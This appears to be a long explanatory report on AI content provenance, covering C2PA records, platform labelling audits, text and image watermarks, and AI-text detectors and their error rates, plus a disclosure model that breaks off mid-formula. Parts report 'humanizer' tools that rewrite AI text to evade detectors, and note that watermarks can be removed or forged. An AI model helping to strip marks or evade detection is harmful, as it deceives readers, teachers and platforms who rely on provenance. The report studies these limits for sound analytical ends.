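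Viewers also have to trust every program that adds an entry to the record. Apple (2026), which built a rival system, objects that an attacker can compromise the chain at any point and that viewers have no way to notice. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) gives the example of a dishonest editor who swaps in a generated image as the last edit. Kherraz proposes that viewers compare the final picture with the original, perhaps by double-tapping it, which leaves some of the checking to them.

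A record can also expose the person who made the file. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The record might identify her even though she has used no AI.

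When the newspaper posts the photograph, the platform usually compresses it into several sizes. The compressed copies no longer match the signed hash, so a platform that wants to keep the record has to sign a new entry, as an editing program does. Discarding the record is easier. Platforms have published little about what keeping it would cost them. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, told Indicator that companies facing real technical obstacles should say what they are. Brendan Quinn, managing director of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, thinks the companies lack only the will to keep the records.

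### What platforms do with AI-made files

AI-made files follow the same route, with the AI provider taking the camera maker's place. Most of the evidence about platforms comes from tests that upload such files. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own generators. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved.

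Many of the remaining failures were mismatches between companies that had each done part of the work. According to IPTC, Meta AI declared its images AI-generated in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put the same declaration inside a C2PA manifest. Instagram apparently read the first format and LinkedIn the second. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex manifests. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the declaration in both formats. This seems a small effort for the benefit, since one change by a generator's maker would reach every platform that reads either format.

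*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit, tested more generators. Researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them from an empty account on September 21, 2026. After 24 hours, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of 59 uploads.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
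|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | – | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |

Instagram's jump is striking, but the two tests used different files, and 17 uploads from one account are a small sample.

In the September test, platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads whose files had a C2PA record and eight of the 21 without one. The record may not explain the whole difference, because some of the files with records also had watermarks. Platforms always labelled Gemini's files, which had a record, a hidden watermark and a visible one. Files from OpenAI, Adobe and the video editor CapCut also had records, but TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, and X labelled both of those but nothing from Adobe or CapCut.

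Of the 23 uploads that platforms left unlabelled, 18 contained some machine-readable sign of AI that the platform could have looked for. The other five came from Luma, whose files had only a visible mark. More work by platforms could therefore have fixed most of the misses in this test, and more work by providers a few, so the platforms were usually what Varian calls the weakest link.

Labelling is less common among posts people see in ordinary use. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 by hand. In posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that viewers could take for genuine. Platforms had labelled 14 of these (33%), compared with 61% of the uploads in the controlled test. Some of the difference probably comes from files that had lost their marks or never had any, which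 platforms cannot fix by reading records better. The true rate may be lower still, because the researchers counted only content with clear signs of manipulation and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

Platforms also cause some of these losses for one another. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original metadata was gone, although Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could still recognise their companies' files. If a viewer saves such a video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has less provenance data to show its viewers. The platform that stripped the data saves some effort, while the other platform's viewers lose the information. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files in a form that C2PA software could read. If a copy of the Gordon's Bay flood video had kept such a label, Threads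 could have displayed it.

A reasonable standard would therefore require platforms to read both common formats, show the result where viewers will see it, and attach it to downloads. Showing the result matters because some platforms read records without displaying them, as Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, acknowledged to Indicator. Even on Instagram, only 60% of the AI labels in the larger collection were visible without opening the post's description. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that at least one platform already does each of the things they recommend. Without published costs, that is the best available evidence that the others could afford to do them. According to IPTC, the EU's code of practice calls for AI companies to preserve marks on files that people give their systems, but a file can lose its marks on a social network without ever entering an AI system.

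### What a valid signature proves

If the record on the flood photograph survives, a reader's software can check it. A valid signature is evidence that someone with the camera's key signed the record's statements and that the protected parts of the file have not changed since. It does not prove that the street flooded last night, or that the camera was pointed at a street rather than a screen. Young and colleagues stress that a valid record does not make the content true, and that a viewer's trust in it has to depend on trust in the signer.

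*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis of C2PA, a standard for signed provenance records, concluded that it did not yet meet its own security goals. In one case, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, because C2PA makes checking for it optional. The makers of checking tools are the least-cost avoiders here, because they can build in the check once, whereas a reader has no practical way of knowing that it is missing.

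Genuine records can also fail. An image that the Arizona Secretary of State's office signed in a pilot project passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that certification relied largely on what companies reported about their own products. They advise against using C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, some of the uses where proof would matter most. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and one later version of the standard incorporate some of their suggestions.

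A viewer who checks a picture for a provenance record will usually find none. Uravation, a Japanese company, analysed 31,734 checks made with its image-checking tool, as reported in Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). Only 5.8% of the images had C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People had chosen to check these images, so the shares may differ elsewhere. When a record showed that AI had made an image, the tool's separate judgement of its appearance reached 70, the threshold for "highly likely", in only 39.9% of cases. A record can therefore identify an image as AI-made when its appearance does not make that clear.

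### Marking the synthetic or certifying the authentic

C2PA works for both AI output and photographs, so someone has to decide which to concentrate on. Marking AI output gives the work to the companies that profit from that output and can mark it automatically, while someone who photographs a flood has to do nothing. However, Susser and colleagues point out that to deter deceivers from removing the mark, a checker would have to treat a missing record as suspicious. Every genuine picture would then need a record too.

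Kherraz would start by signing genuine pictures. Marking AI output works only if nearly every provider takes part, and anyone can run an unmarked model at home. Cameras come from fairly few manufacturers, which governments already know how to regulate. He cites Blu-ray, whose licensing body required manufacturers to build in security and could revoke the keys of compromised players. Camera makers would also have a commercial reason to join, since they could sell provable authenticity when anyone can generate a perfect picture. Users' incentives would improve too, because honest photographers want the record to survive. Attackers would switch from removing records to forging them, as the Nikon case suggests.

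The most ambitious version so far is Apple's Reference Image feature, announced in September 2026 for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. When the photographer switches to a special mode, the image sensor signs the raw data before the phone's operating system can access it. Apple's time service supplies one timestamp from before the picture is taken and one from after. Apple's servers later check the signatures, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign that picture. Every picture gets the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot tell whether two came from the same phone. This avoids a problem Kherraz raises, that a unique key in each camera would let someone link a journalist's pictures.

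Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls Reference Image the most reliable capture method yet, but notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks cover photographs of screens. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same problem and objected that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The feature also needs custom sensors, so Apple cannot add it to older phones with a software update. Apple initially pays for the sensors and servers, but may pass the cost on to buyers of new iPhones.

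People without such a phone would bear the larger cost if others began to treat unsigned pictures as fake. In the earlier worked comparison, 200 of the 1,000 items are AI-made and do $10 of harm in total, and each false accusation costs $1. If 5% of the 800 genuine pictures had a record, treating the rest as fake would produce 760 false accusations, which would cost $760 and prevent at most $10 of harm. The rule would break even only if 98.75% of genuine pictures had records. If a false accusation cost $0.10, the share would still have to be 87.5%.

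The balance is different where a single fake can do great damage and the honest party can prepare in advance. An insurer could ask for signed photographs of a damaged car and accept an inspection instead from customers who can't supply them. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* describes how the British government is trying Content Credentials on some of its own material. The government can afford this more easily than a citizen whose picture it doubts.

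Witnesses to unexpected events cannot prepare in this way. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, began developing tools for verifiable photographs about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Someone who films an attack on an old phone may need proof more than any government press office does, and cannot film it again on a better one. Platforms could protect such people by displaying a valid camera record as evidence that a picture is genuine and not putting warnings on pictures without one.

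## Watermarks in AI output

A screenshot of a picture doesn't keep the signed record, but it copies the pixels, often with any watermark in them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as a reason to use watermarks alongside the company's signed records, which can hold more information. Watermarks are even more necessary for text, because people copy and paste it without the file it came in.

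### How a key marks text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. A text watermark leaves its pattern in choices like this.

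*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains two methods for general readers, one of which is the green-list method. Before each word, the provider's software combines a secret key with the last few words and uses the result to put part of the vocabulary on a green list. The same key and the same words always produce the same list, but the list looks random to anyone without the key. The software makes the green words somewhat more probable, and the model then picks a word as usual. The next word gets a new list because the words before it have changed.

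Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the software doubles the weight of green words. When the good candidates for the next word are evenly split between green and non-green, the model will pick a green word two times in three. Someone writing without the key would pick one about half the time.

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each word and counts how many of the words were on it. If T is the number of words, γ the green share of the vocabulary and g the number of green words in the text, the test score is

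z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is how many more green words the text has than chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, unmarked text should have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 tries.

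Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. This method changes the source of the random numbers used to choose words but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The software draws several candidate words according to those probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, in which the key and the preceding words decide each match. A word Claude would hardly ever use, such as "nubilous" for "overcast", is unlikely to enter the tournament. The detector again checks whether the words in a text fit the key better than chance would predict.

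Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew the digits could later tell from the moves that the numbers came from pi.

### Short texts, fixed wording and false alarms

If the share of green words stays the same, z grows with the square root of the length. A text of 50 words that is 65% green scores only 2.1, which unmarked text reaches about once in 60 tries. Fixed wording lowers z even more. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the model has to write "Mathematica". Much computer code is just as inflexible, although a programmer's comments leave some room. If half the words in a 200-word text are fixed and the other half are still 65% green, the expected count is 115 and z is again 2.1, so fixing half the words weakens the evidence as much as cutting three-quarters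 of the text.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for textGrain, the text watermark the company announced in October 2026. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, OpenAI found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those with 400 tokens. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

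One false alarm in 100 is a much looser standard than one in 90,000. Suppose a university runs this detector on 10,000 short psychology answers, of which ChatGPT wrote 500 with the watermark on. The detector would catch 400 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the other 9,500, so nearly one flag in five would be wrong. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising the threshold to z = 4.2 would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the detector would catch only about 70 of the 500. OpenAI chooses the detector's settings, but loose settings harm the students who are wrongly accused.

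The university could learn its overall share of AI-written answers much more safely. The 495 flags are 4.95% of all answers. Subtracting the 1% that chance would produce and dividing by the 79-point gap between the two detection rates gives the true share, 5%, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point either way. Susser and colleagues recommend this use of watermarks and compare it to testing wastewater for disease. A weak mark is enough, and nobody has to accuse a particular student. The university would need to know how often the detector misses marks in answers of that kind, and the method counts only one provider's output.

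Even a correct flag shows only who chose the words. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chose every word. An essay she writes herself carries no watermark, even if all its ideas came from Claude. Germani and Spitale (2026) object in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that turning a watermark into a label treats such joint work as if it had a single author. They accept watermarks for spotting spam and bots, where no human author is involved. A university that wants to know how much of an essay is the student's own would have to ask her.

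Pictures and sound have far more room for a watermark than text does. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million colour values, and software can change many of them by amounts too small to see. An audio watermark makes similarly small changes to the sound. The extra room can also hold information about people. Susser and colleagues warn that a video watermark could identify the account that made the video, which is much harder to do in text. Anthropic's text watermark contains no information about the user.

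### What embedding costs the provider

The best evidence on quality still comes from Google DeepMind's 2024 paper. In a test covering nearly 20 million Gemini chatbot responses, Google applied the watermark to some of them, compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people comparing marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure that could miss a slight loss in, say, poetry, but a loss that users cared about would probably have shown up over so many responses.

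*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that some critics still object in principle because they think a model should always choose the word that fits best. This objection has some force against the green-list method, which changes the odds of choosing each word, but less against SynthID-Text, because an unmarked model also picks among good words at random.

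The running costs are very small. Anthropic reports a negligible effect on speed and no extra tokens, so a marked answer costs the same as an unmarked one. Most of the work is fitting the watermark to every product. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now carry it, including several launched before the EU's marking rules took effect in August 2026. The watermark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, it may be missing under some settings. Anthropic does not say what this work costs, but a company does it once per model and spreads the cost over all the text the model writes.

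A provider may lose more money from customers leaving over a watermark than it spends on engineering one. In one survey, according to Fábrega and colleagues, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its text. People often don't do what they say in surveys, but a company considering watermarking before its competitors would have noticed the figure. OpenAI held back its text watermark in 2024 partly because it feared losing users. It also worried about stigma for people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language, and OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) explained that audio and images took priority.

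EU law then changed the choice for every large provider at once, because a provider has less to fear from marking its text when competitors have to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the law as their reason for marking text, but their coverage differs. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI is marking eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can switch the watermark on. A teacher in France may therefore receive unmarked ChatGPT text from a student who wrote it while in the United States.

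### How many generators mark

In 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% marked their images adequately. Invisible watermarks seem to have been rarer. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed them: Google, Meta and Amazon. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed only metadata for ChatGPT's images.

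Several companies have since adopted SynthID, Google's family of watermarks. OpenAI added it to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. According to InfoQ (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs have also adopted it. In the September 2026 audit of social platforms, only Luma's unlabelled files lacked any machine-readable sign of AI. It covered ten tools instead of 50 and chose them differently, so the two counts do not show a trend.

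Counting companies also understates how much content is marked, because a few companies produce so much of it. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to daily.dev's summary of a Google announcement. People had used the Gemini app to check for the mark 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items. Most viewers evidently don't check, so these watermarks would help more people if platforms checked every upload automatically.

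### Who can use the detectors

People can remove watermarks or forge them on human work, and in most current systems anyone with the provider's key could forge them. The provider therefore keeps the key secret and runs any watermark checks itself. A newspaper that wants to check a confidential document has to send the text to the provider, and ArentFox Schiff notes that nobody outside the company can confirm the result.

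Letting everyone use the detector carries some of the same risk, since each result could help someone get around the watermark. Susser and colleagues call this the "detection dilemma", a term they take from earlier work. Researchers are trying to let people detect a watermark without also being able to make one, but it is uncertain whether the results will be practical.

Access to detectors for pictures and sound has become much easier. Google's *SynthID Detector* announcement in May 2025 offered access to early testers and a waiting list to other journalists and researchers. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the company opened the detector to the public on October 7, 2026. Access to text detectors is still restricted. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies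 with significant limitations, and the company says it keeps its text detector off the public web because of the risk of errors.

| Company | Pictures, video and sound | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anyone can check images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Not among the formats the public detector accepts |
| OpenAI | Anyone can check images and audio, but only for OpenAI's own marks | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |
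| Anthropic | Anyone can check files for Claude's signed records | Private preview for regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, EU civil society groups and some businesses |

The first row is the nearest thing to a shared detector. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page now invites people to check several companies' output in one place, which is possible because those companies adopted Google's watermark. OpenAI's own tool cannot rule out that another company's model made a file. For text, companies use separate watermarks. Anthropic uses a version of Google's method with its own key, and OpenAI built textGrain. Google has given away its text-watermarking code and OpenAI plans to do the same, which saves other companies engineering work but does not let anyone read their marks.

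A newsroom needs a separate application, account and set of terms for each detector. The EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, publishes a guide to the tools and how to get access to them. If 1,000 newsrooms each needed access to five text detectors, they and the providers would have to arrange 5,000 permissions. A shared service would reduce that to 1,005, one for each newsroom and provider.

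Using several separate detectors also raises the risk of a false flag. If each of five wrongly flags 1% of human text, and their errors are independent, a human writer has a 4.9% chance of at least one false flag. Bringing that back to 1% would mean lowering each detector's false-flag rate to about 0.2%. On OpenAI's figures for 200-token passages, and again assuming a bell curve, that would cut detection from 80% to about 61%. A newsroom that used the five one after another might not realise it had to make this correction, or might not be able to change the settings.

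A study by the European Commission (2026) uses accessibility and interoperability as tests of a good text watermark. Accessibility is how easily people can check for a mark and understand the result, and interoperability is whether one detector could work for every provider and technology. A company can do well on quality and speed while leaving both problems to others.

### When people run the model themselves

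The usual text watermark comes from the software that picks each word, which is separate from the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them with different software, and the developer can't control whether that software adds a mark. Adding one still costs little, but it is now up to whoever runs the model.

Many people use open models through a hosting company, which runs the model on its own servers and controls how it picks words. That company can add a watermark about as cheaply as Anthropic can, and free code lowers the cost further, so the company is probably the least-cost avoider even though it did not build the model. Someone who runs a model at home could install the same code, but a person who wants to deceive others would not. A legal duty on home users would burden the honest ones and be very hard to enforce.

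Developers might be able to put the mark into the weights before releasing them. In 2024, Christ, Gunn and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first watermarking scheme for open language models. It alters the weights so that everything the model writes carries a mark, which a detector can find from the text alone. They proved that the mark is unremovable under certain assumptions. If such a scheme held up in ordinary use, the developer could mark the output of every copy by altering the weights once, and would again be the party able to do it at the lowest cost. Until then, a rule that made developers responsible for every copy of an open model would cover copies they no longer control, and might mainly discourage them from publishing.

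### Embedding and checking

There is a strong case for having the provider embed the watermark when it runs the model itself. Only the provider controls the choice of words or pixels, embedding the mark costs almost nothing per item, and tests have found no loss of quality that users notice. A recipient who had to infer that the output came from AI would spend more and make more mistakes. The obstacle was providers' fear of losing customers, but requiring all providers to watermark reduces that fear.

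Checking for watermarks is different because most of the benefit goes to people who pay the provider nothing. A free text detector costs OpenAI money to run and exposes it to complaints about false alarms, while teachers and editors benefit, including those who use a competitor's products. Google pays for a shared detector for pictures and sound, but it also runs YouTube and a search engine, where it benefits from knowing what is AI-made. The detector works only on output from companies that have adopted Google's watermark, and other companies' users depend on Google's willingness to keep it running.

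A shared detection service for text could pass each query to all the providers and return one answer, with the false-alarm rate set for the whole search. The providers would not need to reveal their keys. Each could pay in proportion to how much text its models produce. No provider has much reason to build the service alone, since it would pay the full cost and the service would be little use until its competitors joined.

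## Detecting unmarked AI content versus asking creators to declare it

Even a perfect watermark detector can't identify AI text that has no watermark, so a reader has to judge it from the words or ask the writer. In May 2026, people accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether the accusation was true. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), critics mocked the magazine as naive, and the charge of misconduct failed. The paper argues that Granta was "just a few months early", because the newest chatbots have become good at recognizing AI text.

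### From a score to an accusation

An AI-content detector gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the item as AI if the score reaches a threshold. Most commercial detectors learned from large collections of human and AI examples, and they look for patterns in an image's pixels or a text's words. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero measures how hard the words are to predict and whether that changes between passages. Its competitor Pangram is a neural network whose makers search for human texts that it mistakes for AI and train it further on those.

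Raising a detector's score threshold produces fewer false accusations but lets more AI text through. The score is not a probability. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, looked for the threshold that gave each detector the widest gap between the share of AI texts it caught and the share of human texts it wrongly flagged. For Pangram, that threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. They advise institutions to start from a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they would accept. An institution can then set each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compare how much AI text gets through.

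Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations, because it is a share of the human texts and not of the flags. Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and its detector catches 90 of those. If the detector also flags 1% of the 900 human essays, 9 of its 99 accusations are false. At 5%, 45 of 135 are false, or one in three. In general, if AI wrote a share b of the texts, and the detector catches a share t of those and wrongly flags a share a of the rest, the false share of its accusations is

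a(1 − b)/(a(1 − b) + tb)

When fewer students use AI, a larger share of the essays a detector flags are flagged wrongly. If AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays, a detector that caught 9 of them and had a 1% false positive rate would also wrongly flag about 10 students' own work.

### Recent error rates

The best text detectors now have error rates well below 1% in most tests. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and as many from each of four AI models. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of those detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words and on passages from three newer models. It gave the models either a short request or five samples of an author's work to imitate.

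| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 test | AI text missed, 2025 test (range across models) | Human text flagged, 2026 test | Plain AI text missed, 2026 test | Imitations missed, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

The 2025 figures are based on a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, which suits some detectors better than others. With thresholds chosen for each kind of text, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of the AI text.

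A detector that raises no false alarms in 1,992 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.15%. Desai and colleagues narrowed the range by testing 9,687 human-written texts in English. Pangram flagged none of them, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. At Carbon's rates, a school where AI wrote a tenth of the essays could expect about one in 1,000 accusations to be false.

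One of the paper's authors works for Pangram and another for Google DeepMind, but other tests also favour Pangram. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors, with Pangram first and most of the open-source tools at the bottom. It also found that Originality.ai tends to flag human text as AI.

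Detectors do worse on short posts and against people who try to evade them. Pangram's false positive rate in the 2025 test rose to 2.5% on human restaurant reviews of under 50 words. All three detectors in Epoch AI's test missed at least 24% of the AI imitations of scientific writing. "Humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to escape detection, have had mixed success. When Jabarian and Imas tried one called StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. A year later, a humanizer called Undetectable AI evaded both detectors.

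These low error rates also apply only to text. Uravation's image-checking tool confidently identified as AI-made, from appearance alone, fewer than half of the images whose records showed they were.

### Non-native writers and edited text

Early detectors were much less fair. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors flagged more than half of these human-written essays but almost none by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven flagged had especially predictable wording. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them. Simplifying the American essays led the detectors to flag more.

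Later results show less bias against non-native writers. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that its own gap between native and non-native writers was significant only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also reports anecdotal evidence of a similar problem for autistic writers. In a stronger test, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost nothing from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. A false positive rate of over half for non-native writers is therefore no longer a fair estimate for a leading detector, although other detectors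 and shorter texts may still show a gap.

Texts that a person wrote and AI polished are now the harder cases for detectors. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a Gemini model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Neither of the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, but after polishing, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. When the humanizer Undetectable AI then rewrote the AI versions, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. A student who has AI tidy her own argument may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then uses a humanizer.

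Whether flagging polished text is a mistake depends on the rules. Karr and colleagues treat the polishing as a stand-in for help that a university might allow, but their prompt also asked for more human-sounding prose, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. AI did shape the wording of these abstracts, so a detector is correct to flag them for that, but a teacher would be wrong to conclude that the ideas came from AI too.

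Newer tools can separate who had the ideas from who wrote the prose. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge both. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a human with the ideas in 99% of the texts where AI had supplied only the prose. If that holds for student essays, a university could allow AI polishing and still look for arguments that came from AI. The distinction matters most to international students. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, so a ban on AI prose affects international applicants more even if the detector is equally accurate for both groups.

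### How well people do

Experienced readers can often tell whether AI wrote a text, but far less reliably than software can. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 essays each, half of them by AI, and rate how likely it was that AI had written them. The officers would rate a random AI essay as more likely to be AI-written than a random human essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the essays the officers thought AI had probably written, GPTZero classified 32% as human or mixed.

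People who know AI writing well are better at detecting it. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. But Jabarian and Imas point out that such readers cannot check the volume of text that institutions receive. Even professionals can miss AI involvement when a person and an AI write together. Germani and Spitale describe *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian author Andrea Colamedici wrote with ChatGPT and Claude and published under an invented name. With at least one exception, experts and critics did not notice the AI's part until the experiment became public.

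### The price of admitting it

The writer knows whether she used AI and could say so with almost no effort. From 2023, the admissions programme required applicants to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. Yet in 2025, 56% of them submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as mainly written by AI. The programme did not run a detector, so applicants had little reason to fear that software would catch them.

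The officers' suspicions did hurt applicants who used AI somewhat. After adjusting for hundreds of facts about each applicant, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or by 2.6 points after also adjusting for essay quality. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays on average, which lowered their chances by about 3.5 or 6 points in total. The study is observational, so other differences between applicants may explain part of this. But with a formal ban in place, admitting to AI use would probably have lowered an applicant's chances by much more than a few points, so hiding it was the better choice for getting in.

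The officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written. Each step up the six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI" went with a rating about 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on another six-point scale, which adds up to more than half a point from one end to the other. Whether AI had really written the essay made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for belief and quality. A human writer whose style arouses suspicion is therefore marked down as much as someone who used AI.

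Experiments with open disclosure mostly find a penalty too. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, review several of them:

- Customers in a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues responded to a sales chatbot much as they did to human sellers, but bought significantly less once they learned what it was.
- Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel heard, though less so when the people knew that AI had written them.
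- Brüns and Meißner (2024) found that disclosure made brands seem less authentic, particularly when AI had replaced human creators and not just helped them.
- For cloned voices, Schanke and colleagues (2024) found that disclosure did not always reduce trust.

The penalty therefore seems to depend on whether the audience was paying for a human's effort or attention. It comes mainly from the audience, not from platforms' rules. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) notes that YouTube says disclosing AI use does not limit a video's reach or its ability to earn money. Spotify says it does not demote music for responsible disclosure.

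### What a missing label suggests

Germani and Spitale warn that if some AI posts carry labels, viewers may start to assume that everything else is human-made, but they did not test this in an experiment. The closest experimental evidence in the review by Wu and colleagues is a 2023 study by Sietsema and colleagues, who put labels resembling nutrition facts on news stories. The labels did not make unlabeled misinformation seem more credible. These labels carry more information than an "AI-generated" tag, so viewers may react differently to AI labels.

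A viewer can reasonably treat a missing label as some evidence that AI didn't make a post. Suppose AI made 200 of the 1,000 posts in a feed. If platforms label 61% of those 200, as they did in the September 2026 audit of ten generators, 78 of the 878 unlabelled posts are AI-made. The viewer should then lower her estimate for an unlabelled post from 20% to about 9%. At the 33% rate the same audit found for deepfakes in ordinary posts, she should lower it only to about 14%. Lowering it to zero would be a serious mistake, because people who want to deceive are the least likely to declare anything.

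### A model of the choice

Wu, Zhang and Mehra study when a platform gains from requiring creators to declare AI content. In their model, each creator makes one item. A human-made item has quality 1 and costs c to make, while an AI item has quality v and costs δc, where δ is less than 1. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue. Viewers value an item with an AI label at a fraction f of its quality, and f differs between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. The platform's detector is right with probability β.

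If the platform requires disclosure, a creator has three choices, with these profits:

- Human work: (1 − r) − c
- AI, declared: (1 − r)fv − δc
- AI, hidden: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

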